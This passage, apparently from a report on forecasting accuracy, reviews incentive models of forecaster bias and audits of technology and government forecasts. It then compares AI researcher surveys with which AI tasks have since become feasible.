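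Competition can have the same effect even when people check every outcome. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, assume that all forecasters know the same true probabilities and one another's forecasts, so only incentives can make them disagree. Employers pay for accuracy and for publicity. The publicity goes to whoever predicts the outcome correctly, and several winners have to share it. A forecaster who predicts x can expect

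pay = base − a(μ − x)² + bP·f(x)/n(x),

where μ is the average outcome, f(x) is the probability of x, n(x) is the number of people predicting x, and P is the value of the publicity. The weights a and b show how much the employer cares about accuracy and publicity.

Forecasters all predict μ if only accuracy matters, but when only publicity matters, they spread out until every prediction offers the same expected reward. With 100 forecasters, 30 will predict an outcome with a 30% chance, and 5 will publicly predict a boom with a 5% chance, even though they privately consider it very unlikely. Each of the 30 expects 0.30 × P/30, and each of the 5 expects 0.05 × P/5, which both equal P/100. When accuracy and publicity both matter, the forecasters with the most to gain from publicity make the most unusual predictions.

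Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 organisations made between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, differed from the mean forecast by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning. The independents also had the largest errors. These results fit the model, but they could also arise because people with unusual, sincerely held views are more likely to set up on their own.

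Losing such a contest does forecasters little harm, because the business press writes about the winners and rarely mentions the worst performers, but winning can matter a great deal. When President Clinton nominated Lawrence Meyer to the board of the US central bank in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice produced the survey's best forecast.

### When caution pays

Forecasters sometimes benefit from keeping their predictions close to everyone else's. The economist Steven Levitt said on Freakonomics, for example, that nobody can blame pension fund managers much for a mistake that all their colleagues made too.

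Ottaviani and Sørensen show that wanting to seem well informed can also make forecasters cautious. In the earlier example, suppose a forecaster's clue is 2, so she expects x to be 1. If she honestly reports 1, her audience can work out that her clue was 2, a full point from where she expects the outcome to be. If she reports 0.5, the audience will think her clue was 1, exactly where she expects the outcome to be. She looks better informed by moving her forecast towards the usual value, but only while the audience believes she is honest. Once people realise she does this, they can no longer work out her clue exactly, and she ends up giving vaguer forecasts, such as "above normal" or "below normal".

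In a contest with many entrants where the closest forecast wins, forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate. If a forecaster moves slightly from her best estimate, further from the usual value, she is barely less likely to be right, but she would share the prize with fewer rivals because most of them are near the usual value. The table applies Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas to the earlier example.

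| Forecaster's situation | Forecast | Mean squared error | Chance of being within 0.5 if x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to look well informed to a trusting audience | 0.25s | 0.63 | almost 0 |
| Reports honestly | 0.5s | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Competes with rivals who also exaggerate | 0.62s | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Competes with honest rivals | s | 1.00 | 0.38 |

A forecaster who competes with honest rivals should behave exactly like the bold forecaster, even though she knows that s/2 is the better estimate. When everyone exaggerates, fewer predictions fall near the usual value, so each person needs to exaggerate less. If the audience instead commits in advance to judging people by the size of their errors, forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimates.

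Ottaviani and Sørensen report that recent studies of stock analysts' earnings forecasts find exaggeration rather than herding. This does not prove that the analysts exaggerate on purpose, since overconfidence would produce much the same forecasts.

### How forecasts change over a career

Forecasters who don't know how good they are have reason to be cautious, while those who know they are good have reason to exaggerate. Well-informed people's honest estimates tend to be further from the usual value, so a bold prediction can signal talent. If people learn about their ability over time, they should become bolder as they get older. Young forecasters might also do the opposite, making a few wild predictions to get noticed and then turning cautious to protect their reputation.

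In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) found that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. He used year-end forecasts in *Business Week* from 1971 to 1992, which covered 118 economists and 15 statistical models, according to The University of Chicago Magazine. Laster and colleagues report that Lamont also found unusual forecasts were common among people whose firms bore their own names. Lamont attributes the pattern to reputation, though older forecasters might just be more attached to their theories.

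In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), Stark repeated Lamont's test on another survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. This could be because that survey is anonymous, so its members cannot gain attention from a bold forecast. But Ottaviani and Sørensen read Stark's results as evidence that anonymous forecasters face much the same incentives as named ones.

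### When journalists choose the boldest

Laster and colleagues also sketch a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card index in which journalists used to keep their contacts. It holds that reporters who want a range of views call someone who is always optimistic and someone who is always pessimistic, regardless of how accurate either has been.

In a simple model, all forecasters say what they believe, and journalists can see their forecasts but not how accurate they are. The forecasters give some event a 30% chance on average, and their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Journalists invite the 5% of forecasters with the highest estimates and the 5% with the lowest. The high group will average about 51% and the low group about 9%. If the true chance is 30%, the guests' mean squared error in estimating it is about 4.4 times that of forecasters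 in general, even though nobody exaggerated or changed their view because of fame.

If the true chance is 50%, however, the optimistic guests are among the most accurate people in the field. But the pessimistic guests are so far off that the mean squared error of all the guests together is about 1.7 times the field's. In this model, inviting both extremes always produces a group that is less accurate than the field. If journalists invited only the optimists, their guests would be more accurate than the field whenever the true chance was above about 38%.

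The model's main testable prediction is that forecasters who often differ from the average will keep differing in the same direction. Levitt's mother, a self-proclaimed psychic, would fit this pattern, because she predicted a stock market crash every year and was right twice in fifteen years. The contest model of Laster and colleagues yields no prediction about direction because it covers only one period.

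If media selection explains why famous forecasters are bold, they should also have been just as bold before they became famous, and should be just as bold in private. If they exaggerate to win attention, they should be bolder in public than in anonymous surveys. Tetlock's anonymous panel was overconfident too, so deliberate exaggeration cannot be the whole explanation. A better test would compare the same people's anonymous and public forecasts, before and after they became well known.

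### What the models suggest about AI forecasters

These studies tested the models on economists, so applying them to AI forecasters is an inference. Independent forecasters are the closest match to the economic data. Those who live off a newsletter or speaking fees need attention and have no prestigious job to attract it, so they have a strong incentive to be bold, and one lucky prediction can make a career. Independents on a forecasting platform that scores every question have much more reason to be honest, unless the platform mainly celebrates whoever comes first.

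Officials are more like Levitt's pension fund managers. They probably lose more from being wrong alone than they gain from being right alone, so they are likely to stay near the consensus or speak vaguely. They would rarely become famous for a bold call and tend to underestimate sudden changes in AI.

Tenure protects academics from most of the consequences of being wrong, but also reduces their need for publicity, so the contest model does not clearly predict whether they will be bold. Lamont's results suggest senior professors will be bolder than junior ones. Media selection probably matters more, because journalists need only a few of the thousands of academics. The best-known professors may therefore be a poor guide to what most professors think.

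Heads of AI companies fit the models least well, because they can affect the outcome and care what their audience does with the forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen's main model assumes that forecasters do neither. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) treats bias from such interests as a separate motive alongside reputation and competition. Laster and colleagues found little sign that economists' forecasts leaned in their employers' favour, but they could not distinguish the firms that gained most from strong growth from those that gained least.

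Journalists invite company heads largely because of their jobs, so media selection probably favors boldness less in their case. Some may have got those jobs through a single bold bet, though, and Denrell extends his argument to entrepreneurs who succeed once. Company heads also see unreleased systems, so a surprising prediction that comes true may result from better information rather than from boldness. Their other forecasts would help to distinguish the two, because a well-informed company head should also be accurate when nothing dramatic happens.

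## Government, industry and academic forecasts checked afterwards

Forecasts from ministries, companies and universities may differ in accuracy if those institutions have different incentives. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked old forecasts about new technology from each kind of institution against what happened. Of the nine attributes they recorded for each forecast, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts from government documents succeeded about as often as the others.

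### How the audit worked

The Tauri Group, a consultancy, did the work for the US Defense Department, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. The article drew on a first round of about 300 forecasts, and Carie Mullins, one of its authors, extended the data in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts working on the extension collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 academic, industry, government and other public documents. They judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and established the outcomes of 1,055. An event that never happens leaves fewer records than one that does, so the unverified half may contain more failures.

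The nine attributes were the forecasting method, the time horizon, the field of technology, the type of prediction, the technology's maturity, its complexity, where the forecast came from, the region it concerned, and the type of publication. Publication type is the closest of these to institutional position. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

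*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarises results in which 38 to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Forecasts based on numerical trends were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Forecasters expected events too early about as often as too late.

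The result for government documents is weak evidence that institutional position doesn't matter. Ministries often get their forecasts from academics and consultants, so the publication type doesn't reliably show who made a forecast. Government forecasts also needed more interpretation than others, which gave the checkers more room to decide what would count as a success. The sample was also small. If 100 of 300 forecasts came from governments and about 35% of each group succeeded, the 95% interval for the gap between their success rates would extend about 11 percentage points either way, so the study would probably miss a real gap of 5 points.

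### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, later paid for a similar study of longer forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), analysts checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all made for at least ten years ahead. The subjects included population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The totals below combine Mullins's success rates for each document by type of publisher.

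| Publisher, as Mullins classed it | Documents | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and intergovernmental bodies | 10 | 113 of 310 | 36% |
| Industry organisations, associations and societies | 5 | 27 of 89 | 30% |
| Strategic analysis firms (only the Hudson Institute) | 1 | 12 of 32 | 38% |

The gap between government and industry success rates is about 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −5 to +17. That interval is too narrow, because forecasts in the same document share assumptions and tend to succeed or fail together. The "industry" label is also misleading, because it covers RAND and the Club of Rome, which are closer to think tanks, and no individual company. A single 1964 RAND study supplied 61 of the 89 industry forecasts, and 11 of those 61 were correct. Without that study, the industry success rate would be 57%.

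Success rates varied more between documents from the same institution than between the three types of publisher. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which extrapolated numerical trends, succeeded 68% of the time, while its *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980–2000*, which described trends in words, succeeded 41% of the time. Two United Nations documents scored around 40%, and two others scored 20% and 25%.

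Method again seemed to matter more. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from expert panels 16%. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the same 1964 RAND study, so the expert figure mostly describes one group. According to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), RAND had developed the Delphi method, which questions experts in several rounds and tells them what the others answered, to improve on ordinary panels. In Mullins's sample, about a third of the events predicted by experts had happened, compared with about two thirds of those predicted from numerical trends. That contradicts the earlier finding that experts are especially good at predicting whether something will happen. When the events they predicted did happen, the experts' dates were off by ten years on average, and were more often too late than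 too early.

Forecasts about the economy succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 37% for technology. But most of the economic forecasts used scenarios, a method that also did badly on other subjects, so the economy may not be inherently harder to predict.

### Problems with the audits

The statistical test in Mullins does not support its conclusion that every forecasting method beat random guessing. The test checked whether any method did significantly worse than a guess. None did, and Mullins took this to mean that they all did better. Expert panels scored below the 21% that Mullins calculated for a guess, so their results give no reason to think they beat guessing, though the sample was too small to show that they were truly worse. The counts do support the conclusion for numerical trends, models and scenarios, if 21% is the right benchmark. Mullins got that figure by assuming that a guesser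 picks any horizon from 1 to 36 years with equal probability, and that the event happens at a random time within 59 years.

Open Philanthropy did not find this benchmark convincing, and advised against drawing major conclusions from the study it had paid for. It objected, among other things, that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1970 forecast that most American offices would have a computer in 2000 has a margin of nine years, so it would count as correct only if most offices first had one between 1991 and 2009. If most offices already had computers in 1988, the forecast would count as a failure, even though it was true in 2000.

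Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to check. One 1964 forecast, among the few predictions about AI in the data, expected automation to advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Nobody can say whether it came true, because it is unclear whether a chess computer would qualify, or a program that can pass an intelligence test but do nothing else. Another forecast from the RAND study expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942, so the people checking the forecasts assumed they had misunderstood it.

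Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities or a simple baseline, so it is hard to tell whether a success rate of 40% is good. Few forecasters had reason to expect anyone to check their answers, so they may not have tried hard to be accurate. Nobody assigned methods or institutions at random, so the audits cannot show what caused a difference in accuracy. For example, NASA may have used numerical trends for the subjects with good data, which were probably easier to forecast.

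### Why forecasts about computing did better

Several audits found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than forecasts about other technology. Albright (2002) examined 100 predictions from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn had co-founded. Kahn was already well known for his work on nuclear strategy, and the book made him the leading figure in professional futurism. Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each prediction on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". By their average ratings, about 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half of those in other fields. The panel's highest-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the lowest-rated was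 human hibernation lasting months or years.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), by a researcher at Open Philanthropy, puts the success rate of Kahn and Wiener's predictions at about 45% and compares it with their confidence. They had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the predictions on the list. They also gave odds of up to five to one in favour of developments on a second, "less likely" list, which implies that they considered everything on the main list more than 83% likely. If they gave each prediction a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Kahn therefore resembles Tetlock's famous, overconfident experts, although he was right about the technology that turned out to matter most.

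Kott and Perconti found a similar difference in 81 military forecasts from the 1990s, nearly all for 2020. They came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a scholar at the Brookings Institution, an army study, and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Their accuracy averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

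Most of the difference between Kott and Perconti's accuracy of 0.76 and the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti gave partial credit, and they counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had successfully demonstrated it by 2020, even if no army had adopted it. A weapon forecast in 1996 for 2020 would pass if it had appeared in 2005, whereas under the 30% rule it would have had to appear between 2013 and 2027. The ten judges were all senior civilian scientists in the US Army, and Kott and Perconti held senior posts in the army's research laboratory, so they had some interest in finding that long-range military forecasts are worth having. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

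Kott and Perconti could have used the five sources for a small comparison of institutions, but chose not to because they thought it unfair to grade a novel as a forecast or a scholar's predictions without their caveats. The scholar, Michael O'Hanlon, had predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while the novelist and the magazine expected them on combat aircraft.

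Albright argues that computing forecasts succeeded because computers and communications had already been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, and continued to do so. This suggests that AI forecasts will be most reliable where they extend a steady, measurable trend, such as the amount of computing power used in training. It gives less reason to trust forecasts of when a specific ability will arrive. For example, forecasters in 1967 could extrapolate the price of a calculation, but they had no trend line for machines' ability to hold a conversation.

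The State of AI Report, an annual review by a technology investor, includes predictions for the following twelve months, which its publisher later grades. Of 69 predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions, 33 (48%) were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Counting each partly right prediction as half raises the success rate to 57%. The predictions came without probabilities and the forecaster graded them, so this small record cannot establish whether the investor forecast better than an academic or official would have.

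### Experts and non-experts on human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used the best-known collection of AI predictions, a database of 257 going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI, 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala found almost no difference between the two groups: 34% of the experts and 39% of the non-experts expected human-level AI in 16 to 25 years. They concluded that expertise added nothing to predictions of this kind, a result that made the collection famous but was wrong.

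Four years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the database had no column recording who was an expert. The column used to compare experts with non-experts recorded how each person had made their prediction (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace, 2016). "Expert authority" meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. AI researchers who gave reasons therefore fell into the "non-expert" group, along with most laypeople. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. He added that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

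Sorting the predictions by each forecaster's actual occupation gives different results. The medians in the table cover predictions made since 2000 and come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the database. Armstrong recalculated the percentages, and Grace published his figures with her correction.

| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Predicted it in 10 to 25 years | Predicted it in more than 75 years |
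|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Each median comes from 16 people or fewer, but AGI researchers clearly expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. This fits the idea that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, but it doesn't show which group is more accurate. Recent fast progress makes the earlier dates look better than they did in 2012, but futurists gave almost the same dates as AGI researchers, so specialist knowledge may have had little effect on the AGI researchers' forecasts.

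Armstrong and Sotala also found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI, and argued that current predictions looked very similar to these failures. The comparison is unfair to people who expect human-level AI soon, because until it exists, only predictions whose dates have passed can be proven wrong. Someone who predicted in 1970 that it would take 500 years can't yet be counted as wrong, even if the prediction turns out to be far off.

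There is little evidence for the common suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and in the cleaned data, forecasters' ages were almost completely unrelated to how long they expected to wait for AI.

Public statements, however, tended to be more dramatic than private opinion. AI Impacts compared the statements in the database with surveys of similar people and estimated that the statements gave dates about a decade earlier. The difference seems to have existed in the field's early days too. All six public predictions from before 1980 expected human-level AI in less than 30 years, which helped give early AI researchers a reputation for wild optimism. But according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, 63 researchers who answered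 a survey by the British AI pioneer Donald Michie in the early 1970s were more pessimistic than that, and not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys.

### How accurate intelligence analysts are

One Canadian intelligence unit has an unusually good forecasting record. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts that the unit's analysts had made over about six years of ordinary work. The forecasts were well calibrated and distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't. Where the analysts' probabilities were off, they were mostly too cautious, whereas Tetlock found that his experts tended to be overconfident. Mandel wrote in *Policy Options* that senior analysts made this distinction better than junior ones, but experience had made virtually no difference in Tetlock's study.

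The Canadian analysts' forecasts may have been easier than Tetlock's. One example in Policy Options gives a 10% chance that either of two countries will decide to start a war within six months. If such wars begin 2% of the time, an analyst who always says 10% will have an excellent expected Brier score of 0.026 without distinguishing dangerous situations from safe ones, and will also look underconfident. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) raises the concern that the two sets of forecasts may not be comparable. Tetlock had removed questions with obvious answers, while the Canadian analysts wrote about whatever their readers needed to know.

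A later paper from the Canadian research, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, addressed part of this objection. It covers 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which used words such as "likely" that the researchers could convert into probabilities. Accuracy was again very good, and the researchers found no evidence that easy topics explained it. For example, the analysts did as well on their most authoritative judgements as on the rest. This makes the good scores more believable, but it doesn't show how Tetlock's experts would have done on the same questions.

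The Canadian unit may also be atypical. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, point out that most intelligence organisations do not monitor their own accuracy. A unit willing to have its forecasts scored is probably more careful than average, and its analysts may become more accurate by learning from the scores.

It is harder to say whether access to classified information makes forecasts more accurate. Superforecasters are often reported to have been about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with such access. That figure compares a weighted combination of many outsiders' forecasts with the prices on a prediction market inside the US intelligence community. Part of the gap therefore reflects how the organisers combined the forecasts, and it does not show that a typical outsider is more accurate than a typical analyst.

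*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) compared the same internal market with traditional intelligence reports, and the market was more accurate. Traders and analysts both had access to secret information, so the comparison tested their methods. But the test was uneven because traders stated numerical probabilities, while the reports used words. The researchers had other people read the reports and estimate the probabilities the analysts had in mind, and any misreading counted against the reports. Analysts who sign a report also answer to their superiors for it, which may make them more cautious than anonymous traders.

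Intelligence analysts' forecasting accuracy is a poor guide to how accurately officials will predict AI progress. Analysts are typically asked whether a government will do something in the next few months, and "no" is usually the right answer, whereas it has often been wrong for questions about AI benchmarks.

### What governments have predicted about AI

Official assessments of AI seldom contain predictions that anyone could score, partly because agencies have other priorities. For *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016), researchers interviewed staff at 11 US government bodies, including the CIA. The staff cared more about keeping up with existing technology than about forecasting, because new developments were arriving faster than they could read about them.

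The two most influential early assessments were both pessimistic. One came in 1966 from ALPAC, a committee advising the American agencies that funded machine translation research. It saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the foreseeable future. This forecast held up fairly well for a few years, although the US Air Force was using a system to translate Russian by the early 1970s. It is plainly wrong about the present. The committee set no date and did not define "useful", so the forecast can be counted as either a success or a failure. The report may also have helped make the forecast true, because American funding for the field fell sharply afterwards.

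The British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the UK's Science Research Council in 1973. Researchers had written to him that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000, and he advised readers to compare such claims with the field's past promises. His doubts about that date proved correct. Lighthill was an outsider to AI with no career at stake in it, which may have helped him discount the researchers' enthusiasm. But he also expected the field to split, with its useful parts merging into engineering and the study of the brain, and AI instead grew into one of the largest fields in science.

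American officials made a more specific claim in October 2016, when the White House's National Science and Technology Council agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. That claim can't be confirmed before 2036, and it already looks much less safe than it did in 2016. Two months later, the president's economic advisers estimated that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, but only 4% of those paying more than $40. They gave no date, so nobody can score the estimate. The language models that followed have been most useful for writing, programming and analysis, which are often well paid.

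Recent assessments contain more numbers. A panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the first *International AI Safety Report* for some 30 governments in January 2025. The report projected that by the end of 2026 the largest AI models would use about 100 times as much computing power in training as the largest models of 2023. This projection depends on recent trends continuing, and the panel gave no probability for it. AI companies rarely publish how much computing power they use in training, so checking the projection will depend on outside estimates.

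The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, mostly measures what they can already do. In its first trends report, in December 2025, it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks these systems could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would be eight times as long after two years. The institute didn't commit itself to that forecast, but anyone could use its regular tests to check it.

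## Surveys of AI researchers compared with what happened

Governments have seldom published AI forecasts that can be scored, but AI researchers have made thousands. Most come from a series of surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. Respondents estimated when AI would reach human level and when it would be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. AI can now do many of those tasks, so the surveys show how accurate researchers have been as a group, but they provide much less evidence about which researchers are the most accurate.

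### Who answered, and how the answers were combined

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main meetings in machine learning, and received 352 replies (21%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the next two. In 2022, 738 authors from the same conferences took part, a response rate of 17%. The 2023 survey added four more publication venues and received 2,778 responses (15%). AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, mentions a fourth survey, from 2024, whose results were still to come.

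The team paid participants and kept the invitations vague so that people with strong views about AI would be no more likely to respond than others. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, so the results mostly reflect academic opinion.

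The surveys asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. They covered 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022, and 39 in 2023. Each person answered questions about only a few tasks. In 2023 each task got about 250 estimates, but in 2016 some got only 24.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fitted a smooth curve F(t), the probability that the event has happened by time t, to each person's answers. They used a gamma distribution and chose the version that minimised

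(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)².

They then averaged everyone's curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The headline date, when the average probability reaches 50%, can differ from what any respondent believes. If half are almost sure that human-level AI will arrive before 2040, and the other half are almost sure it will arrive after 2060, the average stays near 50% between those dates. The headline date would fall in that period, when hardly anyone expects human-level AI to arrive. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

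The best-known survey question is when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which researchers gave this a 50% chance barely changed between the first two surveys, from 2061 to 2060, then dropped to 2047 in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. It is too early to score that forecast, but the predicted dates for many individual tasks have passed.

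### The first gradings

By February 2023, 10 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey had become feasible, according to an early grading, compared with about nine implied by the respondents' answers. The median forecasts earned a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times closer. The respondents had therefore judged the overall pace of progress fairly well.

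The researchers were less accurate about which tasks would come first. The grader rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%. AI had achieved six of the 24 tasks rated at 10% and three of the seven rated at 50%. Giving every task a 28% chance, which assumes nine successes without predicting which, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. The rounding may have worsened their score slightly, since a forecast of 30% counted as 10%.

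In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander initially reached a similar verdict. He compared the median forecast years with his own estimates of when AI had first done each task, and found the forecasts "just right". By his count, the researchers were too early on six tasks and too late on six. His table seems to show that the forecasts were too early on seven or eight tasks, which AI either did late or had not yet done, depending on whether a miss of half a year counts, but the errors still go in both directions. He was most impressed that in 2016 the respondents had expected AI to write good high-school history essays in 2023.

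### Why the 2022 answers changed the verdict

Alexander lost confidence in the forecasts when he graded the 2022 survey, which had the same questions and similar respondents to the earlier one. AI had accomplished nine tasks earlier than the respondents expected, and none later. The respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being accomplished so soon.

Some of those tasks were already feasible when the survey went out. The AI system Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. ChatGPT is a fairer test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges decided that it could do five more of the tasks, which the respondents had expected to take between four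 and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many researchers give whatever number of years sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. The medians in his tables support this. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. The typical forecast date moved three years later between the surveys, half the six years it would have moved if researchers had given the same number of years both times. If researchers say "about six years" in both surveys and the event happens six years after the first, their first forecast will look accurate and their second badly wrong.

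The good result from 2016 also rests on less evidence than 32 independent tasks would provide, because one product, ChatGPT, accounted for five of the 11 successes in Alexander's table. If ChatGPT had come out two years later, the 2016 respondents would have looked much too optimistic.

The grades also depend on who gives them. The February 2023 grader did not count the history essay as feasible, because a teacher had given ChatGPT's essays poor marks, and so scored the forecast that most impressed Alexander as a miss. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted a set of Atari games as beaten in March 2020, while Alexander listed it as unbeaten three years later. The paper also combined the 2016 answers differently, which moved the poker forecast from 2019, the correct year, to 2021.

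Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey of conference authors in late 2019, with similar results. They asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check than whether it is feasible. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would beat the Atari games by 2024. The team itself judged that AI had reached this milestone five or six months after the survey.

### The forecasts in December 2026

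Several more tasks have become feasible since those gradings. The dates in the first two columns are the median forecasts in Alexander's tables.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Feasible by 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | Feasible by 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | Feasible by 2022 |
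| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Feasible by 2023, though graders disagreed |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Feasible by 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Largely feasible by 2026 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not achieved by early 2023 |

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student had scored 90. The theorem task is harder to grade because its full wording requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them.

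These results make the 2016 forecasts look worse than they did in 2023. The forecast that AI would match the best Putnam students in 2051 couldn't be graded as too late until AI had done so, so the early gradings left out what turned out to be the largest errors. The 2016 respondents were wrong by about 26 years on the Putnam and probably by about 40 on theorems. The 2022 respondents were much closer on both, although they had done very badly on tasks that ChatGPT could do.

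The 2023 survey added harder tasks, including solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The conference authors who responded did not expect AI to have an even chance of doing this until some time after 2047. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in 88 hours. A mathematician says OpenAI used his unpublished method, which the company denies, so a strict grader might question whether the agents worked without human help. Either way, the forecast was more than twenty years too late. In a separate expert panel in 2025, a quarter of members gave AI only about a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to Sarma and colleagues.

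Forecasts about physical tasks and games have instead been too early. In 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020 and robots to match shop staff at folding laundry by 2021 or 2022. Neither had happened by early 2023. The Angry Birds forecast may still have been right, because the question was about what a leading lab could do if it tried. No lab seems to have tried seriously, which makes the forecast hard to grade.

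### Differences between groups of researchers

Differences in predictions between researchers in different workplaces are small or uncertain. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, academics expected human-level AI to take about 19% longer to arrive than other respondents did, after adjusting for background and question wording. The 95% interval runs from 16% shorter to 69% longer, so the survey does not show whether academics are more cautious. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found no statistically significant link between expected dates and most background characteristics, including workplace.

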